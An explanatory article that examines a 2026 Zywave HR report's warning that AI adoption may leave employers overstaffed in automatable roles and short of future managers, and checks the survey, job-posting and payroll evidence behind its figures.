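# The 2026 Zywave warning that AI adoption can unbalance an employer's workforce

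## What the Zywave report said and what its figures measure

In a human resources report published on 24 August 2026, Zywave, a company that sells software to the insurance industry, warned that employers adopting artificial intelligence (AI) may keep too many people in jobs whose work AI can now do while losing the people who know how to use it. Zywave also warned that employers who cut junior jobs save money at once but may later run short of managers. The报告 concerns generative AI systems such as Claude and Copilot, which draft text, write computer code and answer questions. Offices have widely adopted these tools since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Both concerns predate the report. The consulting firm Mercer and the British Standards Institution had each published a version of one of them within the previous year, and economists have studied most of the links in the argument separately.

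### The report and its readers

Zywave wrote its *HR Midyear Market Outlook* (2026) for insurance brokers. Many US employers buy health cover and other staff benefits through brokers, who compete partly on the advice they give to clients' human resources (HR) departments. The report covers five subjects: the effect of AI on the labour market, the growth of gig work, burnout, employees' confidence in the labour market, and the extra payday in 2026 for employers who pay every two weeks. For each subject, it describes the causes, what the trend means for the workforce, and the steps it recommends employers take before the end of the year.

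Three companion reports, on commercial insurance, employee benefits and wellness, came out on the same day. *Zywave reports say AI reshapes insurance & HR markets* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered all four reports and discussed the staffing question in a few lines. The trade publication Human Resources Director (HRD) published the fullest quotations on 28 August, in *AI tools create workforce imbalance risk for employers, report warns* (2026).

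Zywave has a commercial interest in the subject because it gains when brokers and their clients worry about falling behind on AI. The page that offers the report carries a banner for Zywave Apex, which the company markets as an AI platform for insurance. Zywave also surveyed more than 1,400 US employers and announced in July 2026 that AI had become a defining factor in how employers choose their brokers, according to Coverager's *New Zywave Survey* (2026).

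Nearly all of the report's figures come from other people's work, so they are worth checking at their source. Zywave itself uses the word "compiles" to describe what the report does. The 99% on its page comes from a Mercer survey, and the statement that postings for repetitive work fell 13% while postings for analytical, technical or creative work rose 20% comes from a study of job advertisements. Nothing on the page or in the press release suggests that Zywave surveyed employers itself for the part on AI and jobs.

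### The wording of the warning

HRD paraphrases Zywave as saying that AI is reducing the scope of work that requires employees. Meanwhile, demand is growing for employees who can work alongside AI, and they can earn more than similar workers who lack that skill. Zywave wrote that employers who neglect either trend risk both "overstaffing roles that AI can absorb" and losing "talent that knows how to ...".

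"Talent" here means AI-capable workers, employees who can use AI tools productively in their own jobs, such as an accountant who uses an AI system to check a month's invoices in an afternoon. Engineers who build such systems are specialists, and evidence about what they earn does not apply to the accountant.

Zywave separately warned about cuts to entry-level roles, which are open to people with little or no work experience. It argued that these cuts may save money in the short term but endanger the development of future mid-level managers. In this promotion pipeline, junior staff gain experience and fill senior or managerial posts some years later. An employer that cut these roles would run short of managers only when the people it never hired would have been due for promotion, whereas an overstaffed employer overpays every month.

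The two warnings can also conflict, which the passages in HRD don't mention. If entry-level roles contain a lot of routine work, the jobs an employer would cut to reduce overstaffing are often the ones it would have to keep to protect its pipeline.

Zywave proposes reskilling, which means training existing staff for changed jobs. It wrote that employers who invest in reskilling now and prepare people for "AI-augmented roles" will be better placed as the divide grows between "AI-capable and AI-excluded workers". It expects organisations that have become fluent with AI tools to run more efficiently through late 2026 and into 2027, and to attract applicants who assume they will use AI at work. The passages HRD quotes include no details of the type of training or its cost, and no example of an employer that has tried it with a known result.

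The word "imbalance" is probably not Zywave's. HRD uses it in its headline and first sentence, but it does not appear in any of HRD's quotations, on Zywave's page, or in the press release as reprinted in Coverager's *Zywave 2026 Midyear Market Outlooks* (2026). The word fits the two-sided warning reasonably well, since that describes too many people of one sort and too few of another. It fits the point about future managers less well, and it suggests a condition that somebody has measured, although Zywave offered no measure of balance.

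### The 99% figure

Zywave says on its page that 99% of leaders expect AI to "drive headcount reductions" within two years. It says the survey covered 825 members of the C-suite (a company's top executives, those with "chief" in their titles) and 1,650 HR leaders. The figure comes from Mercer's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), where the wording differs in two ways.

Mercer attributes the 99% to "executives" and reports HR leaders' views separately. Moneywise's *99% of CEOs say they're planning AI layoffs* (2026) gives the same two sample sizes and also attributes the figure to the executives. So the figure is very probably based on 825 people, not 2,475.

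The larger difference is that the executives expected AI to lead to "at least some headcount reduction", and Zywave left out "at least some". An executive at a company of 10,000 would agree with the original statement whether they expected to lose five posts or 2,000. Near-unanimity is therefore unsurprising and is very little guide to how many jobs are at stake. It also does not establish that there will be layoffs, because a company can shrink by leaving vacancies open. Moneywise's headline departs further from the original than Zywave did, turning an expectation held by several kinds of executives into a plan held by chief executives.

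The figure is a forecast for the two years after the survey. Mercer collected the data online in September and October 2025, through an outside fieldwork provider, from about 12,000 executives, HR leaders, investors and employees in 16 geographies and 16 industries. The two-year period therefore runs to the autumn of 2027, and less than half of it had passed when Zywave cited the figure.

Mercer (2026) also reported, in a press release of 25 February 2026, that 65% of executives expected to redeploy or reskill between 11% and 30% of their workforce because of AI over the same two years. Redeployed workers stay on the payroll, so many of these executives seem to have expected a large reshuffle of staff with some reduction in headcount.

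A survey by the consulting firm Accenture shows how much the question matters. Around half of UK business leaders feared net job losses across the economy, up from a third two years earlier, according to The Star's *Half of UK executives think AI will mean fewer jobs* (2026). That question took into account the jobs AI creates and covered the whole economy rather than an executive's own organisation. The respondents also differed, so wording doesn't fully explain the difference between 99% and about half, but it probably explains much of it.

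According to Forvis Mazars' *The AI talent trap* (2026), the UK's Office for National Statistics reported in May 2026 that more than nine in ten businesses using AI had seen no change in their overall workforce size. Forecast reductions were therefore far greater than those firms had noticed. This does not refute Mercer's executives, because the two years their forecasts covered had barely begun. The figure is also a share of businesses, so cuts at a few large employers might barely affect it, and a business that replaced ten trainees with ten experienced hires would report no change.

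Mercer's release also describes a "talent paradox", in which organisations may need fewer people for the same work because of AI, yet cannot find enough people with the skills that future roles will demand. This closely resembles Zywave's two-sided warning. Some 54% of C-suite executives named scarcity of talent as the main force shaping their staffing plans, and 59% of HR leaders reported difficulty attracting people with vital digital skills. Both figures concern recruitment, so they are at best indirect evidence for Zywave's warning, which is about losing AI-capable workers whom the employer already has.

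### The figures on entry-level cuts

HRD supported the warning about junior jobs with figures from the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body. HRD wrote that 39% of employers had cut entry-level roles and "another 43%" expected such cuts this year. HRD appears to have added the figures itself, since it does not attribute them to Zywave.

The original report is BSI's *Flourishing in the AI Workforce*, published on 9 October 2025. The polling firm FocalData surveyed more than 850 business leaders in Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US between 14 and 25 August 2025. BSI's companion report, *Trust in AI* (2025), describes what seems to be the same poll, with respondents from start-ups to multinationals, but counts eight countries instead of seven. This discrepancy has no obvious bearing on the results.

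The 39% is the share of leaders who said entry-level roles had already been "reduced or cut" because of efficiencies from AI in research, administration and briefing tasks. It doesn't measure how many jobs were lost, since "reduced or cut" covers both a firm that dropped one trainee post out of forty and a firm that closed its graduate scheme. Because the statement names AI as the cause, a leader who hired fewer juniors in a weak market, in the same year the firm bought AI tools, had to judge how much of the change to attribute to AI.

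The 39% is a share of the leaders polled, not of all employers. Half of the large firms had cut junior roles, against 30% of small and medium-sized ones. Those rates average 39% only if about 45% of respondents came from large firms. Large firms employ many people, but they are a small minority of employers in any economy. A poll with a smaller share of large firms would have produced a lower figure.

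The 43% is a forecast, and HRD's "another" misleadingly implies that this group is separate from those who had already cut, so that 82% of employers had cut or expected to. BSI made no such claim. In its breakdown for large firms, half had already cut and 53% expected further reductions. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so some leaders must have given both answers. For the whole sample, the share who had cut or expected to cut is between 43% and 82%, and the published figures do not narrow it much.

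HRD also changed the date of the forecast, presenting it as a current expectation. The leaders spoke in August 2025 about "the next year", a period that ended in August 2026, the same week HRD published. Hiring records would be needed to show whether the cuts happened.

Later polls suggest that more business leaders now expect fewer junior roles. The Star reported that in the Accenture survey, the share of UK leaders who expected AI to increase demand for entry-level roles fell from 40% to 15% in two years, while the share who expected it to reduce demand rose from about a fifth to almost 40%. According to Moneywise, the consulting firm Oliver Wyman found that the share of chief executives looking to reduce junior roles over the next two years rose from 17% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. (The match with BSI's 43% is a coincidence.) These polls also measure intentions and expectations.

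Kate Field, BSI's global head of human and social sustainability, also warned of a weaker skills pipeline and suggested that senior leaders may be "pulling up the ladder". A quarter of the leaders polled thought AI could do all or most of the tasks of an entry-level colleague, which lends some support to the idea that reducing overstaffing can conflict with protecting the pipeline. BSI also analysed the annual reports of 123 multinational corporations and found that terms for automation appeared almost seven times as often as "upskilling" or "retraining". These counts reflect what companies choose to tell their shareholders, which might understate or overstate what they spend on training.

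### Less work for people, or fewer people

In HRD's paraphrase, AI is delivering real reductions in work that needs headcount. Zywave's press release says AI is "redrawing the workforce, not shrinking it" and that the labour market data point to "reallocation, not reductions". These statements do not necessarily conflict, because the first is about the amount of work that needs staff and the second is about the size of the workforce.

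Suppose ten clerks in an insurance office each spend a fifth of the week typing in data, and an AI system takes this over. The office now needs two fewer clerks to do the same amount of work. Its headcount falls if it dismisses two clerks or leaves the next two vacancies open, but not if the same ten handle more claims or two of them move to customer visits. According to a footnote in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Stanford University study of AI and employment, higher productivity in an occupation can lower or raise employment there, depending partly on how strongly demand for its output responds.

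The effect of AI also depends on how a firm uses it. In automation, AI does a task in place of a person, as with the clerks' data entry. In augmentation, AI helps a person do the task, as when a clerk drafts a letter with AI and then corrects it. A job usually includes both kinds of task, so Mercer's *Reinvent for a human advantage* (2026) advises employers to break jobs into their parts and ask where AI can "substitute, augment or transform work".

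So Zywave did not contradict itself, but the press line goes further than its evidence supports. The evidence is job postings, which show what employers are looking for, not how many people they employ. Postings can shift towards analytical work while the total workforce grows, shrinks or stays the same. The line is also hard to reconcile with the 99% on Zywave's own page, unless the line describes the labour market so far and the 99% is a guess about individual companies up to 2027. And overstaffing can be a risk only where an employer would do better with fewer people in a given role. All of Zywave's statements fit a weaker claim, that the make-up of the workforce is changing sooner and more visibly than its size. HRD quotes Zywave making much the same point in response to data that ranked AI as the leading reason for announced job cuts in the first half of 2026. Zywave called the full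 picture "more nuanced" and the shifts "quieter", and it acknowledges in the press release that entry-level pipelines are thinning as a result.

Researchers who test such claims can seldom observe which tasks AI performs in which office. Many studies, including *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, rely on AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. Exposure does not measure actual use, so jobs in a law firm where nobody has ever opened an AI tool may still score high. A single score that counts both doing and assisting also does not show whether automation or augmentation will follow.

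### What has to be true for the warning to hold

Zywave's two warnings share a starting point and then part ways. The risk of overstaffing and lost talent turns on what AI does to existing work and on what AI-capable workers can earn elsewhere. The risk to the supply of managers needs a longer chain of events over several years, and one broken link would be enough to stop it. Evidence that AI-capable workers are in fact staying put, for instance, would leave the worry about managers untouched. Laid out in order, with the advice to reskill at the end, the steps are these:

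1. AI takes over enough of the work in some roles that an employer could run them with fewer people, and demand does not grow enough to keep everyone busy.
2. Employers respond by hiring fewer junior staff, and AI is the reason, as opposed to a weak economy or higher employment costs.
3. AI-capable workers can get a wage premium from other employers, and they leave when their own employer does not match it.
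4. Junior staff learn things from entry-level work that they will need as managers and cannot easily learn in another way.
5. A smaller intake of junior staff leaves too few candidates for managerial posts years later, even after employers hire from outside and allow for any fall in the number of managers they need.
6. Employers fail to correct course in time, although the later cost is foreseeable.
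7. Reskilling, or some other remedy within an employer's means, changes the result.

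## Which work AI takes over, and when that cuts jobs

A job consists of several tasks, and AI takes over tasks one at a time. If an AI system enters an accounts assistant's invoices, the employer still needs someone to chase late payers and calm angry customers. The job disappears only if the employer then decides to use the time saved to cut staff, which has its own obstacles.

Estimates of how much work AI can take over depend on what researchers count. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* cites an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of tasks for about 80% of US workers, and more than half for about 19%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used records of what people use Claude for to estimate that AI can automate nearly 5% of a medical records technician's tasks. The two estimates are not directly comparable, since "affected" includes tasks that AI only helps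 with, but AI could clearly be used for much more work than it is now.

Demand for workers also depends on how the affected tasks are spread within a job. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, compared a job's average exposure to AI with how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks. At the same average exposure, demand for workers holds up better when AI does a few tasks well and barely affects the others, because workers can shift their effort to the remaining tasks. Hampole and colleagues add that workers may also get better at those tasks, which can raise demand for the job. Their data run from 2010 to 2023, so most of the AI they studied predates today's chatbots.

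### The hours a team of ten would save

Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week and spend 40% of that time on structured tasks, such as copying figures between systems or sorting standard requests. If AI halves the time these tasks take, each person saves eight hours a week. The team saves 80 of its 400 hours, which on paper equals two full-time jobs.

But someone has to check the AI's output. If checking uses up a quarter of the saving, 60 hours remain, or one and a half jobs. The quarter is an assumption, and the true share could be much higher. *The AI hiring paradox*, from the large staffing firm Robert Half, uses the term "AI tax" for the time spent learning the tools, validating their output and building oversight. In TechTarget's *AI is supposed to cut lots of jobs*, Tori Paulman of the research firm Gartner warns employers against creating a "human approval factory", where staff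 spend their days reviewing and correcting AI agents. Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the cloud services company Caylent, says in the same article that getting human-level quality from AI occasionally costs more than using a person.

Growth in demand can use up the remaining hours. The team now needs 340 hours for work that used to take 400, so in 400 hours it can produce 400/340, or about 1.18 times as much. If demand rises by about 18%, all ten people are busy again. More generally, let *s* be the share of hours spent on structured tasks, *r* the fraction of that time AI saves, and *c* the fraction of the saving lost to checking. The net saving is *n* = *s* × *r* × (1 − *c*), here 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.15, and output has to grow by *n*/(1 − *n*) to absorb it.

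Some departments can't expand their output when AI speeds up their work. A payroll office runs one payroll a month however quickly it works, while a sales team can always call more customers. When the consulting firm BCG models job losses, it therefore considers not only which tasks AI can automate, but also whether AI replaces or augments workers and whether demand for what they produce can grow.

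Even with no growth, an employer can seldom cut exactly one and a half jobs, because the saving is spread across ten people at six hours a week each. If all ten do the same work, the employer can leave one vacancy unfilled, because nine people supply 360 hours and the work needs 340. Eight people would supply only 320, so the second post has to stay. If the ten do different work (one runs payroll, one handles claims, one sits at reception), the employer may be unable to cut any post, because six free hours in payroll are not enough to staff reception. A company with 1,000 people in identical jobs could manage with 850. Size may therefore be part of why large firms in BSI's poll were more likely than smaller ones to have cut junior roles.

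Freelancers sell work by the task, so they lack the protection that employees get from having a mix of tasks in one job. The Brookings article reports that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI had about 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings after generative AI tools arrived.

Researchers have measured much smaller time savings among employees than those in the example. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to employment records. AI chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, and the study found no effect on hours or earnings. In a team of ten, 3% is 12 hours a week, or less than a third of a job, and the team would fill that time by producing about 3% more. The tools have improved a lot since 2024, so 3% is probably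 too low for 2026.

### The study behind the 13% and the 20%

Zywave's main figures on the changing mix of jobs come from "Displacement or Complementarity? The Labor Market Impact of Generative AI", a working paper by Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard Business School, Saleh Zakerinia of Ohio State University and Wilbur Xinyuan Chen of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They released it in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. Harvard Business School's account of the paper, which the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE) reposted as *Enhance or Eliminate* (2026), describes its design and main results.

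The researchers used a dataset of nearly all US job vacancies from 2019 to March 2025. The postings came from the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, according to Asia Business Daily's *Will My Job Be Replaced*. The researchers also had ChatGPT judge whether generative AI could automate each of more than 19,000 tasks in 911 occupations, using task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They used these judgements to give each occupation an automation score. A score near 1 means that AI could probably replace the work. Interpreters and translators scored 0.8, and journalists 0.54. Only 164 occupations scored above 0.5.

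The team also calculated an augmentation score for each occupation from its shares of exposed and unexposed tasks. Jobs with high augmentation potential, such as microbiologist, financial analyst and clinical neuropsychologist, combine work that AI can do with work that needs a person.

Job postings for occupations with a lot of structured, repetitive work fell by 13% after the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, while postings for more analytical, technical or creative work grew by 20%. SUFE's repost gives no reference point for either figure except the launch. The 13% could be a fall from an earlier level or a fall relative to other occupations, and anyone quoting it would need to know which.

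The 13% fall in postings for repetitive work and the 20% rise in the other group don't show whether total demand rose, because that also depends on the size of each group. If 50 of 100 postings were for repetitive work and the rest were in the other group, the fall would remove 6.5 and the rise would add 10, so the total would grow. If 70 were for repetitive work, the fall would remove about nine and the rise would add six, so the total would shrink. Readers therefore need the group sizes to check Zywave's line about "reallocation, not reductions."

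The data end in March 2025, 17 months before Zywave published its report, and the researchers say the longer-term effects remain uncertain. They found that employers were changing the content of jobs as well as their number. Employers listed 7% fewer skills in postings for automation-prone occupations and asked for more AI-related skills, such as writing prompts, in postings for augmentation-prone ones.

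Higher interest rates, rather than AI, may explain at least part of the fall. The largest reductions were in finance and technology, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Iscenko and Millet showing that highly exposed occupations cluster in such rate-sensitive sectors. Postings for these occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT was available and around when the US central bank started raising rates sharply. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that another group found similar results. However, higher rates do not obviously explain the 20% rise.

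Other studies of US vacancies have found little effect on the total. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI*, also used Lightcast data and saw little sign of a distinct AI-driven decline in exposed occupations. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no reduction in postings at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI, though they warn that totals can hide losses in particular occupations. The Dallas Fed found in September 2026 that firms more exposed to AI had shifted their postings away from automatable work. These results are compatible if employers are advertising about as many jobs as they otherwise would, but in a different mix.

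Employment data are consistent with this. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, calculated that unemployment among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found no statistically clear effect of generative AI on vacancies or separations (all departures, including layoffs) in exposed occupations. The August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* also reports no economy-wide displacement, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has fallen 19% behind that of their less exposed peers.

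### Four ways to need fewer juniors

*Will AI Replace Juniors* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) gives four reasons why young workers could lose ground. AI may make junior staff more productive, so that three trainees produce what four used to. It may also take over their tasks, since employers tend to give juniors the searching, summarising and simple coding that current systems do well. Employers may keep junior posts but fill them with work that more senior people used to do, and then look for applicants who can already do it. Rost and Stephany call this "seniorisation". Finally, senior employees may give AI the drafts and calculations they used to give a team of juniors, and then check the results.

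A drop in junior employment looks much the same in payroll data whichever of these explanations is correct, but they have different implications for which workers employers need. If productivity is the cause, employers need fewer juniors for both simple and complex tasks. If AI is taking over tasks, the loss should be concentrated in simple work. Seniorisation should raise demand for juniors who already have advanced skills, and pairing seniors with AI should raise demand for seniors.

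To separate some of these, Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and consultancy. They registered their hypotheses in advance and added their questions to a quarterly business survey that ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, posts to chief executives. The answers came in between June and August 2026.

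All the managers had to imagine that their company had a long-term need for extra capacity for tasks that entry-level employees typically do. A random selection of 730 firms received a version with standardised, clearly structured tasks, such as data maintenance or simple research. The other 705 received a version with tasks that required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee.

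For standardised tasks, the average answer was 3.2, just above the middle of the scale. Complex tasks lowered it by 0.54 points, to slightly below the middle. The drop appeared in every subgroup the researchers examined, including small and large firms and light and heavy users of AI. This supports the idea that the tasks juniors do matter more than their junior status, but it doesn't rule out an additional productivity effect. Even for routine work, the typical manager was far from certain to choose AI.

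The managers also rated how important it was for a person to review the AI's results. They gave this a 4.3 for standardised tasks, and complexity raised the rating by only 0.15 points, partly because there was little room for it to go higher. They wanted people to check even data maintenance and simple research, where AI is supposed to save the most. Employers who don't allow for checking when they estimate savings are therefore likely to overstate them.

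Before seeing the scenario, the managers said how they expected AI to affect their own hiring over the next two years. The percentages below leave out firms with no need for the type of employee in question.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to hire more experienced people, who could supervise the AI. Instead, the managers expected to hire fewer people at both junior and senior levels, with the larger reduction among juniors. So the survey gives little support to the idea that employers will replace juniors by hiring more seniors who use AI. Large firms were the most pessimistic, with 43% of those in the information economy expecting to hire fewer entry-level staff.

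These are hypothetical choices and forecasts by German managers, and the sample overrepresents large firms relative to the German economy. The percentages count firms, not hires, so large increases at a few firms could outweigh small reductions at many. Still, the most common answer by far was that AI would make no difference, whereas Mercer's executives were nearly unanimous.

### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

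Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason given. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October, according to the firm's latest count, published on 3 December (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, according to the Chinese finance portal CFi.CN's *November AI layoffs surge 16-fold* (2026). That is 28% of the total, while market and economic conditions accounted for a third, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

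Eleven months of data are a better guide than a single month. The 2025 figures here come from BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025), and the last two rows are calculated from the first two.

| Announced US job cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| All other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
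| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% |

Cuts attributed to AI were 2.6 times as high as a year earlier. AI's share of all cuts more than quadrupled, growing faster than the number of AI cuts only because other cuts halved. A 92% fall in government cuts accounts for more than half of the drop in the total. If cuts for other reasons had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would be about 11%.

The monthly numbers also vary widely. Employers had attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). They attributed fewer than 9,000 more to it over the next three months combined, then almost 21,000 in November.

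The count's biggest weakness is that employers supply the reason for each cut themselves. Human Resources Director points out that the count is not an independent measure of what drove the cuts. A company with falling sales may well prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told the publication that the labour data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

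The German survey may show the same problem. Rost and Stephany found that 41.9% of firms whose revenue had fallen and was expected to fall further thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with more ordinary results. Some of these managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway. Others may be looking harder for savings because they need them, in which case AI would be part of the cause. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

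According to TechTarget, Gartner attributed less than 1% of the 1.4 million layoffs it examined from 2025 to productivity gains from AI. That is fewer than 14,000, compared with the 54,836 cuts that employers attributed to AI in Challenger's count for the same year. The two sets of layoffs differ, but much of the gap may come from employers who cut jobs because they expected AI to save work, before it had done so. However, an employer who leaves a vacancy open has no job cut to announce, so Challenger's count may miss the most common way of shrinking a team.

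Zywave's readers have some reason to pay attention. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, for all reasons, the industry's highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Inland News Today reported that Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans. Such plans can take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, wants to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

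This evidence shows that a growing number of employers believe AI lets them manage with fewer people, but it only weakly supports Zywave's claim that other employers are overstaffed. For them to be overstaffed, AI would have to save enough time on balance, and demand would have to stay flat enough, to leave people without useful work. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The Danish results suggest it was rare in 2024. Overstaffing is now most plausible in large departments where many people do the same structured work and the volume of that work is fixed.

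### Posts cut and later restored

Employers can also make the opposite mistake, which Zywave's warning leaves out. A manager who hears that AI saves the team of ten 80 hours a week might dismiss two people. But checking the AI's work uses up a quarter of the saved hours, so the remaining eight people have 320 hours for 340 hours of work, and the manager has to hire again.

Robert Half reports that three in ten employers eliminated positions after introducing AI and later added them back. It says these employers underestimated how much human judgement and context the roles required. If the three in ten are a share of all employers surveyed, as the wording suggests, the share among employers that cut positions must be higher.

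The figure needs some caution because Robert Half earns its money by finding staff for employers, and it gives no date or sample size for this result. It also doesn't say how many posts each employer cut or restored, or whether the restored posts had the same pay and duties and went to equally junior people. Robert Half also reports in the same article that 35% of hiring managers are placing greater emphasis on experienced over entry-level talent, so some of the posts may have come back at a higher level.

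The result may also help explain why so many businesses notice no change. An employer that cut three posts in spring and restored them in autumn would correctly report that its workforce was the same size as before, even though it had paid for three dismissals and three rounds of recruitment. When a team is only slightly overstaffed, waiting for someone to leave is usually a cheaper way than dismissal to find out whether the work has gone.

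## How far AI has reduced the hiring of junior staff

When an employer leaves vacancies open, nobody is dismissed, but the people who miss out on those jobs are often young. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent US graduates at 5.7% in June 2026, against 4.1% for all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). In a ZipRecruiter survey, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Zywave's warning about future managers depends on those graduates being at least partly right, because if a weak economy is the only cause, junior hiring should recover when the economy does.

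AI's effect on junior hiring is hard to isolate because several other things changed for young office workers at about the same time. US interest rates began rising sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. A post-pandemic hiring boom was also ending. US job postings peaked at almost 7 million in the first quarter of 2022, according to LinkUp's *AI Jobs* (2026). And many offices kept remote work, which makes new starters harder to supervise.

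Raymond and Dillon (2026) found in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024 at big firms that never bought GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that helps programmers write and correct code. Some of those firms may have used AI in other ways, but a fall of a third at firms without the leading coding tool suggests that hiring would have dropped a good deal even without AI.

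### A 19% gap and an 11% fall

The best-known figures come from US payroll records. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise their August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used anonymous monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure and followed employment in each age group.

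Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other group.

The 19% is therefore a relative decline, which measures a shortfall against a comparison group and can occur even when employment grows. If exposed employment had grown by 2%, it would still have ended up about 7% behind. Exposed employment did fall, but reading the figure as one in five junior jobs lost would nearly double the actual loss. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of that loss.

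The gap is still growing. It was 15% by the same measure in July 2025. Older workers show no similar gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, so these occupations are not simply in decline.

Two further patterns suggest that AI is contributing to the declines. The researchers used records of what people ask Claude to do to distinguish automation from augmentation. They found the declines for young workers in occupations where people mostly automate, handing whole tasks to the AI. They also grouped states by how much people there use Claude. In the states with the most use, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, more than in any other group.

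Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Their checks, shown below from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, illustrate why. Each estimate is the difference, in percentage points, in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Each row controls for a different characteristic of the occupations.

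| Allowing for | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Allowing for education makes by far the largest difference. It halves the gap among firms tracked since 2018, and among those tracked since 2021 it leaves a gap that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The payroll data can't distinguish between two explanations. AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. Or something else, such as the pandemic's disruption to education, may have hurt graduate jobs, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

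The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. The relative employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which leaves about 17 to be explained by something else.

It is also unclear how well ADP's clients represent the country. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, while the payroll records gave 13.2 for a comparable period. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give 21 and 23 points. So the pattern looks solid in the kind of office where an insurance broker works, and doubtful as a description of the whole economy.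 (The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey, which may account for some of the difference.)

### Firms that bought a coding tool because their contract came up

A more direct approach is to compare firms that bought AI with firms that did not, but the two groups differ even before the purchase. Raymond and Dillon show how badly this can mislead. When they simply compared buyers of Copilot with other firms before and after the release of ChatGPT, the buyers' hiring of technical staff fell by 10.1% relative to other firms, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. These results could be used to argue either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, but both mostly reflect the buyers' unusually heavy hiring in 2021.

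The researchers needed a reason for buying Copilot that was unrelated to a firm's hiring plans, and they found one in the timing of software contracts. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs a platform where companies store and review their code. All 5,414 firms in the study were already paying for the platform when GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. The firms average about 8,300 employees and together employ 38% of US programmers. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and the study uses GitHub's sales records.

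Each firm had a date for reviewing its GitHub contract, set before Copilot existed. During a review, the firm's lawyers, security staff and buyers are already involved, so adding a product is fairly easy. At any other time, a manager who wants Copilot has to write a business case and wait for each department's approval. Some firms had their review early in 2023 and others much later, so for a while the first group had an easier chance to buy Copilot.

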